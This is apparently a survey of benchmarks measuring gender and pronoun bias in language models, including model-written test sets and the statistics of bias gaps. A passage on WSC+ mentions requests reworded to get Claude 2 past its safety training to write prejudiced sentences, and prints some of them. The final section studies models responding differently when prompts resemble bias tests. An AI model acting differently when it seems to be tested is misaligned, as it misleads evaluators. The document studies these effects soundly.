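*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) distinguishes three uses of "they" in English: plural, generic ("any driver who loses their licence") and specific ("Sam forgot their keys"). Anyone building a pronoun test has to deal with all three.

Singular "they" causes three problems. First, a system that treats "they" as plural can't link it to one person, so it fails regardless of what the sentence means. Second, "they" can be ambiguous. In "The advisor met the student to discuss their future", the future could be the advisor's, the student's or one that they share, while "his" would rule out the shared reading. Third, a program that swaps "he" for "they" in "he was late" produces "they was late", and the bad grammar might then cause a wrong answer. In *WINOPRON*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found that 17% of the Winogender templates,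 or about 20 of the 120, needed changes before they worked with singular "they".

Current language models classify most uses of "they" correctly. Hartmann had 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models classify 174 examples from Reddit, divided roughly equally among the three kinds. The best model, Kimi K3, classified 94.5% correctly, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the 48 people with a background in English. But it was significantly less accurate on specific singular "they" than on plural "they", while people did about equally well on both. Plural "they" is by far the most common kind in ordinary text, where Hartmann calculates that the best model would score 98.6%. An unbalanced test would therefore almost hide this weakness, just as a test with few feminine pronouns hides a weakness on "she". Hartmann's task covers only how many people "they" refers to, not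 which person, and it leaves out uses that remained ambiguous.

### Grammatical case and WinoPron

English pronouns also change their form according to their role in the sentence, which linguists call case. "He" is the subject form (nominative), "him" the object form (accusative) and "his" the possessive. Gautam and colleagues found that Winogender is very uneven in this respect:

| Case | Winogender templates | WinoPron templates |
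|---|---|---|
| Subject (he, she, they, xe) | 89 | 120 |
| Object (him, her, them, xem) | 4 | 120 |
| Possessive (his, her, their, xyr) | 27 | 120 |

With four object templates, Winogender can say almost nothing about "him". WinoPron has a pair of templates for each of 60 occupations in each of the three cases, and every template takes four pronouns, which gives

60 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 sentences.

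Gautam and colleagues also made the twins in WinoPron identical except for the pronoun. Some Winogender twins were not parallel. In one pair, a counselor discloses something to a patient, but in the twin the patient discloses something to the counselor, so a system that always picks the person mentioned first gets both right. The researchers also reworded the templates to suit every pronoun, mostly by using past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were". Finally, they wrote a version of each sentence that mentions only one person, to check whether a system can do the task at all. A third annotator, who had not written the sentences, judged all of them grammatical and 98.2% to have a single correct answer.

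All nine systems the researchers tested scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by an average of 10 F1 points. The drop ranged from 0.6 points, for a small model that scored at chance on both sets, to 21.1 points. The table gives F1 scores for five of the systems. LingMess and CAW-coref are dedicated coreference systems, and FLAN-T5 is a family of language models that Google trained to follow instructions.

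| System | Winogender | WinoPron | Subject | Object | Possessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 85.5 | 64.4 | 73.5 | 52.2 | 67.4 |
| CAW-coref | 81.3 | 67.3 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 66.5 |
| SpanBERT-large | 82.0 | 70.1 | 77.2 | 59.5 | 73.6 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 97.4 | 89.0 | 94.7 | 82.5 | 89.7 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 97.5 | 88.8 | 96.7 | 79.1 | 90.7 |

Object pronouns were the hardest for every system. FLAN-T5-xxl did about as well on WinoPron's subject pronouns as on Winogender, where three quarters of the templates use that case, so most of its drop from Winogender to WinoPron must come from object and possessive pronouns. Gautam and colleagues suggest that frequency partly explains the difficulty of object pronouns, since "him" occurs about half as often as "he" or "his" in large training datasets, but they do not rule out peculiarities of their own sentences. Even when a sentence mentioned just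 one person, SpanBERT-large scored 67.5 on object pronouns and 99.3 on subject pronouns, so the difficulty is not only in choosing between two people. Perhaps the model treated the object pronoun as referring to someone outside the sentence, as a reader would in "The counselor called him."

The results by pronoun differ far more between systems:

| System | He | She | They | Xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
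| LingMess | 79.2 | 76.3 | 67.5 | 8.5 |
| CAW-coref | 79.6 | 76.6 | 63.7 | 38.6 |
| SpanBERT-large | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 88.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 88.0 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 90.2 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 87.3 |

LingMess linked "xe" to the right person in only 4.4% of the sentences, but it was correct whenever it linked "xe" to anyone. It evidently fails to recognize "xe" as a pronoun, a fault Cao and Daumé also found in older systems. The largest FLAN-T5 models treat the four pronouns almost alike. The researchers think this may be because FLAN-T5's training included coreference tasks with instructions.

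### Separating bias from inability

A wrong answer with "xyr" may mean that a system associates the pronoun with the wrong person, or that it can't understand the sentence whatever the pronoun. Gautam and colleagues separate the two as follows:

1. They keep the pairs of twins for which the system links the pronoun to one of the two people, rightly or wrongly.
2. Of these, they keep the pairs that the system solves with at least one of the four pronouns, which suggests that it can do the task.
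3. They look for other pronouns with which the system picks the same person in both twins. If it picks the occupation both times, they call this a positive bias between the pronoun and the occupation. If it picks the other person both times, the bias is negative.
4. They divide the number of biased pairs by the number of pairs kept.

In one pair of twin sentences, a counselor tells a patient about the counselor's qualifications in psychology or the patient's insurance, using a pronoun for the owner. If a system solves both sentences with "his" but links both the qualifications and the insurance to the patient with "xyr", the pair counts as a negative bias between "xyr" and counselors. If the system fails with all four pronouns, the pair is excluded as a case of inability.

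Step 2 is a weak check for poor systems. A program that guesses at random solves any given pair with a given pronoun one time in four, so its chance of solving the pair with at least one of four pronouns is

1 − (3/4)⁴ ≈ 68%.

It would pass the check on about two thirds of the pairs, and many of its later failures would look like bias. This makes the method more convincing for strong systems.

Gautam and colleagues tested two sizes of SpanBERT on the set. The smaller one showed more bias, although it solved only 24.3% of the pairs, about what guessing would achieve. But it wasn't guessing at random, since it gave the right answer with all four pronouns on half the templates. Both models had more negative biases than positive ones. The biased occupations rarely matched between cases. For example, the smaller model had a positive bias between "them" and managers but a negative one between "their"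 and managers. The researchers conclude that each case has its own biases, but each occupation has only one pair of sentences per case, so some of the mismatch may come from the wording. They acknowledge that the set can reveal bias in a system but can't show that a system has none.

### Filling in a declared pronoun

WinoPron tests whether a system can identify the person a pronoun refers to, while MISGENDERED tests whether it can choose the right pronoun for a person. Each MISGENDERED question states someone's pronouns, for example that Aamari uses xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself, and continues with a sentence that has a blank for one of them. Hossain and colleagues tested models with up to about seven billion parameters by calculating which of 11 pronouns in the right case had the highest probability under each model. The models were right on 75.9% of the questions with "he" or "she", 34.2% with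 "they" and 7.7% with neopronouns, which is slightly below the 9% expected from picking one of the 11 at random.

The models also often used the pronoun that matched the name instead of the declared one. For people who use "he", the models were right 92.1% of the time when the name was a man's and 34.7% when it was a woman's. For "she", the figures were 44.2% with men's names and 91.4% with women's. The models had learned which pronoun usually goes with a name, the same information that the name lists encode.

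Models likely fail on neopronouns partly because these pronouns are rare in the training text. In one large web collection, masculine pronouns occur 220 times as often as "xe" and its forms, and some apparent neopronouns are something else, such as "CO" for Colorado. Neopronouns also complicate research on how models work. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* studies only "he", "she" and "they", each of which a model processes as a single unit of text, and so leaves neopronouns out.

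*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with five newer models. The neopronoun column gives the average over the same eight neopronouns that Hossain and colleagues used, and the last column gives this average when the prompt included solved examples.

| Model | He | She | They | Neopronouns | Neopronouns, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2023 study | 75.4% | 76.3% | 34.2% | 7.7% | – |
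| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 61.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% | 89.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude had almost solved the task by mid-2025, and models have improved a good deal since. DeepSeek's 21% on "he" is too low to be explained by poor English. Adding examples raised it to 77.9%, so the model probably misunderstood what kind of answer the prompt required. Case also affects accuracy here, though differently than in WinoPron. Without examples, the five models averaged 84.5% on subject forms, 79.3% on object forms and only 63.9% on reflexive forms such as "xemself".

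Tang and colleagues also added a task that equates pronouns with gender. The model reads a sentence in which, for example, Alex cries and is referred to as "xe", and must say whether Alex is male, female or non-binary. Only "non-binary" counts as correct. GPT-4o scored 99.2% and Claude 91.4%, but Claude's score fell to 41.7% when a person with a woman's name was referred to as "he". The task can show that a name influences a model more than the pronoun does. But to score perfectly, a model must assume that everyone who uses "xe" is non-binary, which Hossain and colleagues explicitly reject. A model that declined to infer a gender would fail.

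### Rewriting longer texts

Outside of tests, people rarely state their pronouns just before someone refers to them. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) paid 100 native English speakers to write 640 messages, emails and notes, averaging 66 words. Each text is mainly about one person, identified by a name, an occupation, a title or a family term, and refers to that person as "he", "she", "they" or without a pronoun. The researchers then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text once as journalism and once as humor. They counted an error if the new version gave the person a gendered pronoun that the original lacked, or changed the person's gender.

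When the original used "he" or "she", the models made such errors in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender, which followed the stereotype. In one case, a social worker with no stated gender became a "nice lady". If the noun suggested neither gender, the models chose "he" more often than "she". They sometimes also misread singular "they" as plural, so that one roofer became several "guys".

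GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, filled in "they" correctly 98.2% of the time when the question declared the pronoun, but it often replaced "they" in ordinary messages, probably because they use the word without stating that the person prefers it. Changing "they" to "she" may happen to be right about the person, but it adds information that the writer left out. ProText detects this kind of error, which MISGENDERED can't. However, ProText has no neopronouns, because none of its writers used them, and it leaves out combinations such as "mom" with "he", which the writers found confusing.

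Results also depend on how a test is scored. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, adapted three misgendering tests, including MISGENDERED, so that each could measure both the pronoun a model finds most probable and the one it uses when writing freely. Across six models, the two measures disagreed on 20.2% of the questions, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". A good score for filling in blanks therefore does not reliably predict what a model will write.

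Two of the researchers then read 2,400 of the generated texts and found errors that the automatic scoring had missed. The scoring checks only the first pronoun, which may refer to someone else, so it overlooks wrong pronouns later in the text. Some models avoided pronouns and repeated the name, which the scoring counts as correct. Llama-3.1-70B did this particularly often for people who use "xe". Other errors involved no pronoun, as when some models wrote that Elizabeth is a girl after reading that Elizabeth's pronouns are he/him/his.

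## Test sentences written by language models

People wrote WinoPron and ProText by hand. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) observe in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* that language models reach the top scores within months of a benchmark's release, while new tests are slow and expensive for people to make. A language model can write thousands of sentences on request, about any pair of jobs.

A language model has its own habits, such as favorite names, jobs it tends to give to women, and plots it repeats. If a single model writes a whole test, its habits shape every sentence, compared with the 24% of OpenBookQA shaped by one worker's habits.

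### Searching for real sentences instead

Searching existing text is another way to get a large set of test sentences. Levy and colleagues based 14 search patterns on the grammar of Winogender and WinoBias sentences and ran them on Wikipedia, medical abstracts and Covid-19 research papers. Each pattern contains a job title and a pronoun that should refer to the same person. One of them finds phrases like "an officer who distinguished himself". The resulting set, BUG, has 108,419 sentences, about three quarters of them from Wikipedia.

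This text was not balanced by gender, so 76% of the pronouns are masculine. Judged by employment figures, about 50% of the sentences match gender stereotypes, 28% contradict them and the rest are neutral. A published balanced subset has only 25,844 sentences.

People checked 1,700 sentences and found 85% of the labels correct. Of 30 errors examined more closely, 20 came from patterns that fit two different meanings. For example, in a sentence about a physician who respects "her" autonomy, "her" refers to the patient, Ann, but the pattern labels the physician as a woman.

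Errors like this can distort a gender gap. The sentence about Ann counts as anti-stereotypical, so a system that understands it loses a point on anti-stereotypical sentences. If 20% of the anti-stereotypical labels and 10% of the pro-stereotypical ones were wrong, a perfect system would appear to have a ten-point gap. Levy and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their coreference test by using only sentences people had checked. On these, SpanBERT scored 10.2 F1 points higher on masculine pronouns than on feminine ones and 6.0 points higher on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. After further training on BUG's anti-stereotypical sentences, the gaps fell to 5.8 and 2.9 points, and the overall score fell by one point. Their machine translation results come from the whole set, so wrong labels are more likely to distort them.

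### How GPT-4o wrote SynthBias

Wang and colleagues object that BUG's labels are noisy and that a model could memorize its 14 patterns. They made SynthBias as follows:

1. They paired the male-stereotyped jobs in WinoBias with the female-stereotyped ones, leaving out pairs whose shares of women differ by less than about ten points, such as salesperson and editor. Nearly 400 pairs remain.
2. They asked GPT-4o for 15 sentences at a time about each pair. One prompt asked for ambiguous sentences (type 1), in which the pronoun could be either person. The other asked for clear ones (type 2), in which it could be only one. Each prompt contained three good examples, three bad ones and a list of rules.
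3. A program removed sentences that broke the rules, for example by having two pronouns or a pronoun before both jobs.
4. Paid raters who had passed an entrance test judged whether each sentence made sense and whether the pronoun could refer to each of the two people. At least four raters judged each sentence, and up to ten if they disagreed.
5. The researchers copied every surviving sentence with the pronoun's gender reversed.

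A sentence was kept if more than 75% of its raters found it coherent and they agreed on how to read it. For an ambiguous sentence, at least 75% had to accept both people. For an unambiguous one, at least 75% had to accept one person and fewer than 25% the other.

| Stage | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Sent to raters after the automatic filter | 20,178 |
| Rejected as incoherent | 508 |
| Rejected because raters did not agree on the reading | 3,792 |
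| Kept | 15,878 (7,066 ambiguous, 8,812 clear) |
| After adding the copies with the other pronoun | 31,756 |

The raters rejected 21% of the sentences, mostly for unclear reference rather than bad English. According to the paper's appendix, the pronouns were swapped after the rating, so raters saw only one version of each pair. The check therefore could not show whether some raters read the same sentence differently with "she" than with "he". Xie and colleagues had avoided this problem in Counter-GAP by having people label all four versions of a passage.

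SynthBias is ten times as large as WinoBias and has 2.6 times as many different words. Vocabulary grows more slowly than text, so this is a real gain in variety. However, the spread of distances between sentence embeddings, another measure of variety, is almost the same (0.085 compared with 0.082).

The paper prints a random sample of nine clear sentences, and they look rather alike. Five involve praise or gratitude, as when a sheriff thanks an accountant for "his" support. In eight, the pronoun refers to the person mentioned second. Nine sentences are too few to prove a pattern, but if it holds throughout, a program could do well by always choosing that person, and swapping pronouns would not change that. Wang and colleagues did not remove predictable questions the way AFLite does.

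### Measuring fairness by certainty

Wang and colleagues also proposed UCerF, a measure that compares a model's certainty on the two versions of a sentence. A model may resolve both "her" and "his" correctly, but with high certainty for one and very low certainty for the other, a difference that accuracy alone does not capture.

The researchers add "The pronoun 'her' refers to the" after the sentence and look up the probability that the model gives to each of the two jobs as the next word. They rescale the two probabilities to p and 1 − p and calculate

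H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)
perplexity = 2^H
certainty c = 2 − perplexity.

Perplexity is 1 when the model is sure and 2 when it is evenly split, so c runs from 1 down to 0. The desirability D of an answer is c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. The fairness of the pair is then

U = 1 − ½ |D(he) − D(she)|,

and UCerF is the average of U over all pairs, where 1 is perfectly fair.

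The paper gives an example for Falcon-40B, a model with downloadable weights, in which a physician compliments a nurse on "her" or "his" thoroughness. Both pronouns refer to the nurse.

| Pronoun | Nurse | Physician | Perplexity | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Her" | 83.0% | 1.7% | 1.103 | 0.897 |
| "His" | 38.6% | 37.1% | 1.999 | 0.000 |

Falcon chose the nurse both times, so there is no gap in accuracy. But U = 1 − ½ × 0.897 ≈ 0.55, because with "his" the right answer had a probability only slightly above one half.

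### What the measure found for ten models

The table gives results on the clear sentences. Equalized odds, a standard fairness measure, adds up the differences in error rates between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences, so 0 means the error rates are equal. The table omits the equalized odds figures for the two Llama models because the paper's figures are identical to the models' accuracies, which is probably a mistake.

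| Model | Accuracy, SynthBias | Equalized odds, SynthBias | UCerF, SynthBias | UCerF, WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 64.5% | 0.341 | 0.815 | 0.808 |
| Falcon-40B | 84.0% | 0.253 | 0.793 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.4% | – | 0.784 | 0.924 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 85.1% | 0.238 | 0.749 | 0.840 |
| Falcon-7B | 70.4% | 0.345 | 0.743 | 0.806 |
| AmberSafe | 70.7% | 0.294 | 0.736 | 0.826 |
| Pythia-12B | 73.9% | 0.389 | 0.733 | 0.783 |
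| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | – | 0.719 | 0.764 |
| AmberChat | 70.4% | 0.387 | 0.711 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9% | 0.309 | 0.678 | 0.778 |

Mistral-7B ranks in the middle on accuracy and equalized odds but last on UCerF, because its confidence is very high even when the pronoun has led it to a wrong answer. This ranking seems solid, since when Wang and colleagues replaced perplexity with two other estimates of uncertainty, Mistral was still last of the eight models they compared.

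Pythia-1B's first place is less informative. The model is small and right less than two thirds of the time, and it scores well because it rarely has high confidence in its answers. On a multiple-choice version of WinoBias with three options, its accuracy was 33.9%, about chance, but its UCerF was 0.999. Wang and colleagues recommend reading UCerF together with accuracy. When they multiplied the two for eight of the models, Falcon-40B came first and Pythia-1B fifth.

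The measure has a more serious problem with ambiguous sentences. They have no right answer, so the formula sets D to c whichever person the model picks. A model that is equally sure that "she" is the nurse and "he" is the physician gets U = 1, although the pronoun alone decided its answer. Some published scores for ambiguous sentences are also lower than the formula allows. Mistral's average certainty on WinoBias's ambiguous sentences was 0.825, so its UCerF should be at least 0.825, but the paper reports 0.745. The researchers may have calculated the score differently, so the rankings on ambiguous sentences are hard to interpret.

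All ten models were less accurate on SynthBias than on WinoBias, and Llama-3-70B fell from 96.8% to 86.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harder and more varied sentences, but questionable official answers may also contribute. In one SynthBias sentence, a physician and a nurse discuss a patient's condition before "he" or "she" makes a decision, and the official answer is the physician. Falcon-40B chose the nurse for "she" and got a U of 0.33. That choice follows a stereotype about women, but the official answer also relies on the assumption that nurses don't make decisions. Dropping "the" before "nurse" and changing "a decision" to "the decision" raised U to 0.46, so small changes in wording can noticeably change the score of an individual pair. All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

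### Models as writers of Winograd schemas

SynthBias sentences aren't paired as twins, which are harder to write because one small change has to reverse the answer. In *WSC+*, Zahraei and Emami (2024) tested whether models could write twins by comparing four kinds of prompt on Claude 2. Two annotators judged whether the questions met the Winograd rules. With chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, only 14.7% were valid. The best prompt, which asked the model to imagine three linguists building the answer together and criticizing each other at every step, produced 49.3% valid questions.

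They then used this prompt with GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Besides traditional twins, they asked for ambiguous sentences and for "offensive" ones, in which choosing either person would express a prejudice. The right answer for both ambiguous and offensive sentences is "neither".

| Type | Candidates | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 3,800 | 1,364 | 36% |
| Ambiguous | 1,060 | 534 | 50% |
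| Offensive | 1,254 | 1,102 | 88% |
| All | 6,114 | 3,026 | 49% |

The models were much better at writing single sentences that invite prejudice than at writing schemas, partly because a single sentence has fewer rules to follow than a pair of twin sentences.

When Zahraei and Emami asked Claude 2 for racially offensive sentences, it also produced sentences about religion, disability, age, wealth and looks, which they call "bias leakage". In one, a white woman and a black woman are shopping when "she" steals a purse. In another, a janitor and a CEO share an elevator and "he" breaks wind. These results show what a model can write when someone asks for prejudice and rewords the request to get past its safety training, but not how often such content would appear in an ordinary test.

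The sentence recorded for sex has a different fault. In it, a female doctor and a male nurse are treating a patient when "she" notices an allergic reaction. Of the two, only the doctor can be "she", so the pronoun is an agreement cue, and a model that answers "the doctor" shows no bias.

The three routes compare as follows:

| | BUG | SynthBias | WSC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Authors of articles and research papers | GPT-4o | GPT-4, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 |
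| Size | 108,419 | 31,756 | 3,026 |
| Human check | A sample of 1,700 | Every sentence, before the pronoun swap | Every question |
| Faults found | 15% wrong labels, left in the full set | 21% rejected | About half rejected |
| Masculine to feminine | 76 to 24 | Equal | The researchers aimed for balance |

### Names, jobs and plots that models prefer

Short stories show a model's habits most clearly. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using simple requests such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7%, and a lighthouse in about half.

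These habits don't reflect ordinary writing, since "Elias" was 900 times as frequent in the generated text as in recent English novels. The researchers could search the training data of one model, OLMo 3. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the last phase of training, when developers shape a model's behavior, contained any of the 11 words. A small part of the training data may therefore create a strong habit, which would make it hard to predict a model's word choices from its training data.

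Repeated names cause a specific problem in a pronoun test, because a question about two people with the same name has no answer. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured repetition in stories by 20 models in four languages. If a name occurs c times among N characters, the probability that two random characters share a name is

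Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1)), summed over all names.

If four of ten characters are called Elias and the other six names are all different, the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name is 12/90, or 13%. The models' average was 7.3%. The rate of name clashes within a single story, measured separately, was 4.3%. Forbidding the most common names moved the repetition to other names and more than halved the share of real names. Counting names across the whole collection and penalizing those already in use reduced the average to 0.4%. Test makers can also take names from a public list, or use only job titles, as SynthBias does.

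Text written by language models can also be skewed by gender. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o, to begin stories about people in 106 occupations, 75 times for each, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Most models made between 65% and just over 80% of the characters women. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only 5.

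The order of the occupations still followed stereotypes. Suppose people think that 10% of nurses, 60% of lawyers and 95% of mechanics are men, and a model makes 0%, 15% and 60% of them men. The model includes more women in every job than people expect, but it ranks the jobs in the same order. Chen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of occupations and 0 if they agree no more than chance. All ten models' rankings were closer to people's ratings of how masculine a job is than to US employment figures. For GPT-4o the difference was small (0.57 compared with 0.54).

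Chen and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to correct older biases caused the surplus of women, since 82% of the main characters in stories by the older GPT-2 XL were men. This is weak evidence, because the models also differ in size and training text.

The direction of the skew also depends on the task. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, used ChatGPT-3.5 to write sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by him/her" for their GenderLexicon dataset. After three annotators corrected the sentences, 837 distinct ones remained. GPT-4o mostly created female characters in the stories, but it preferred "him" in these sentences 72% of the time.

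GenderLexicon also tests whether words other than the job title suggest a gender. When Sabir and Sharma replaced the job with "someone", GPT-2 XL's share of "him" fell from 51% to 40%. Words about recipes and crafting may therefore carry gender associations of their own, and in a generated test, those words come from the model that writes the sentences. Sabir and Sharma report that nouns lean toward women and verbs toward men, but the result for verbs depends on which word embeddings they use.

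Swapping pronouns, as in SynthBias, gives men and women the same sentences, which removes any surplus of women or link between women and cooking, but not the links between jobs and roles. If GPT-4o usually has physicians make the decisions and nurses receive the compliments, the swapped copies repeat this pattern for both genders. Chen and colleagues studied stories rather than test items, as did Hamilton and Mimno, and nobody appears to have counted the roles and plots in SynthBias or WSC+, so there is little direct evidence of skew in pronoun tests written by models.

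### Whether models do better on their own tests

A model might also have an advantage on questions it wrote itself. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on mathematics and language-understanding questions that each had written. They divided each model's score on its own test by the average score of a reference group, then subtracted the same ratio for a test made by people. If a model scores 66% on its own test, where the group averages 60%, and matches the group average on the human-made test, its advantage is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10. The measured advantage averaged 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding.

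Wrong answer keys explained 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that writes a wrong answer into the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, so the mistake is scored as correct. Topic choice and writing style mattered much less. In SynthBias, people decided whom the pronoun referred to, which should remove most of this effect.

Xu and colleagues found that language models have an advantage when translating texts they wrote themselves, even when an independent program judges the translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and each model then translated all the texts into English. Each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the others' texts. When the models also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26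 and 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first. The researchers attribute part of the advantage to repetitive writing in languages the models handle poorly, and think the effect is minimal in languages such as English.

The only figures for pronoun questions show no advantage for the model that wrote them. In Zahraei and Emami's test, GPT-3.5 did worst on the questions it had written itself, with 36.1% right when chance was 33%. It may have written more of the kinds of question it found hard, and the annotators had already removed its faulty ones. GPT-4o, which wrote the SynthBias sentences, was not among the ten models that Wang and colleagues ranked on them, so their ranking can't show whether it has an advantage.

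## What a small gender gap on a benchmark shows

After Sakaguchi and colleagues had trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande, it answered about 97% of Winogender's questions correctly. Its gender gap, here the difference in accuracy between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences, was 0.8 points for sentences with "she" and 0.8 points for sentences with "he". After training on DPR, the set that undergraduates wrote, the gaps were 1.6 and 0.9 points. The researchers conclude only that the gap is smaller after WinoGrande. A reader might go further and conclude that such a model treats men and women alike, which depends on four assumptions:

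- The sentences for the two groups are equally hard.
- The test has enough sentences to measure the gap precisely.
- The model does not behave differently because a question looks like a test.
- The gap on the test predicts how the model treats people in use.

### Equally hard sentences

With Acc for accuracy, the two gaps are

ΔF = Acc("she", pro-stereotypical) − Acc("she", anti-stereotypical)
ΔM = Acc("he", pro-stereotypical) − Acc("he", anti-stereotypical).

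Winogender has 240 sentences with "she" and 240 with "he". Half of each set is pro-stereotypical, so the accuracy for each pronoun and stereotype condition comes from 120 sentences, and every published percentage matches a whole number of correct answers out of 120.

| Training data | "She", pro | "She", anti | "He", pro | "He", anti | ΔF | ΔM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 118 | 116 | 116 | 115 | 2 sentences | 1 sentence |
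| WinoGrande | 117 | 116 | 116 | 117 | 1 sentence | −1 sentence |

The improvement for "she" therefore comes from one sentence. For "he", the gap is the same size both times, and the published 0.9 and 0.8 differ only because of rounding. After WinoGrande, the model answered one more "he" sentence correctly in the anti-stereotypical set than in the stereotypical set, but the published table omits the minus sign because it gives only the size of each gap.

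The sign helps to separate a stereotype from a difference in difficulty. For any one pronoun, the pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences are different sentences, and one set may simply be easier. But every sentence changes sides when its pronoun changes. In an example from Rudinger and colleagues, a librarian helps a child choose a book because "he" likes to encourage reading. Most librarians are women, so the sentence is anti-stereotypical, and with "she" it becomes pro-stereotypical. Suppose that a stereotype is worth s points to the model, and that the sentences in which "she" fits the stereotype are d points easier than those in which "he" does. Then

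ΔF = s + d and ΔM = s − d, so s = (ΔF + ΔM) / 2.

For the model trained on DPR, s is 1.25 points. For the one trained on WinoGrande it is zero, because with either pronoun the model got 117 sentences right in one set and 116 in the other. The signed result is slightly better than the published one, although the formula assumes that the stereotype affects both pronouns equally. Equal difficulty is also not enough if a sentence does not clearly express a stereotype. In a 2021 audit, Blodgett and other researchers found this fault in four benchmarks.

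### How many sentences a two-point gap needs

Differences of one or two sentences could easily be chance. The standard error of a gap between two groups of n sentences, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

For ΔF after WinoGrande, the standard error is about 2.2 points, which gives a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The true gap could lie anywhere between −3.4 and +5.1 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since Winogender's sentences are not independent. Each template occurs once with a named participant and once with "someone".

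Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 98% and 96% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 sentences.

The four groups require about 4,500 sentences in total, more than nine times as many as Winogender has with "he" and "she". Testing a model that is right about 80% of the time requires about 6,300 sentences per group, because its scores vary more.

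Comparing the two versions of each sentence is more efficient. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model is right only on the pro-stereotypical version, and c the number in which it is right only on the anti-stereotypical one. Over n pairs, the accuracy gap is (b − c)/n, and pairs with two right or two wrong answers add no noise. If gender made no difference, six pairs with exactly one right answer would all favor the same version only 2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 3% of the time. If a stereotype makes the model fail only the anti-stereotypical version in 2% of pairs, and the reverse never happens, about 400 pairs give an 80% chance of seeing at least six such failures. With Winogender's 240 pairs, the test would miss the effect about two times in three.

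A test also shows less about bias when a model answers almost every question correctly. After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa got only 14 of the 480 sentences wrong. If it relies on stereotypes only when a sentence leaves the answer open, a test made of clear sentences would almost never show it.

Measures based on a model's confidence also need large samples. *The Confidence Trap* shows this by drawing random samples from 771 WinoBias sentences and calculating one model's calibration error on each. With samples of 50, the error averaged 0.263, with a standard deviation of 0.038. With samples of 500, it averaged 0.240, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The 0.008 is too low because samples of 500 from 771 sentences overlap heavily, but small samples clearly make the error less stable and somewhat too high.

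Failing to find a gap also does not show that the gap is small. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used equivalence tests to check whether eight current models favor applicants with upper-class Chilean surnames. These tests set in advance a difference small enough to ignore, here 0.10 standard deviations, and check whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Five models passed. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano had no detectable preference, but their estimates were too imprecise to pass. The estimate of RoBERTa's Winogender gap after training on WinoGrande would also be too imprecise to pass with a limit of two points.

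### Prompts that look like a bias test

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, investigated whether language models behave differently when a prompt resembles a test of gender bias. They named a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how likely six models with downloadable weights were to use "he", "she" or "they" for a person who has it. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender, for example by asking for the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind instead of the "word", and whether it gave an explicit instruction or left the model to continue a sentence. They used four kinds of task: continuing a text, naming an association, answering a multiple-choice question and filling a blank. The last two require an instruction, so there only the mention of gender varied.

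They measured the difference between two prompts as

distance = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|),

where each change is in that pronoun's share of the total probability. If the shares go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 20% and 40%, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, meaning that 30% of the probability has moved.

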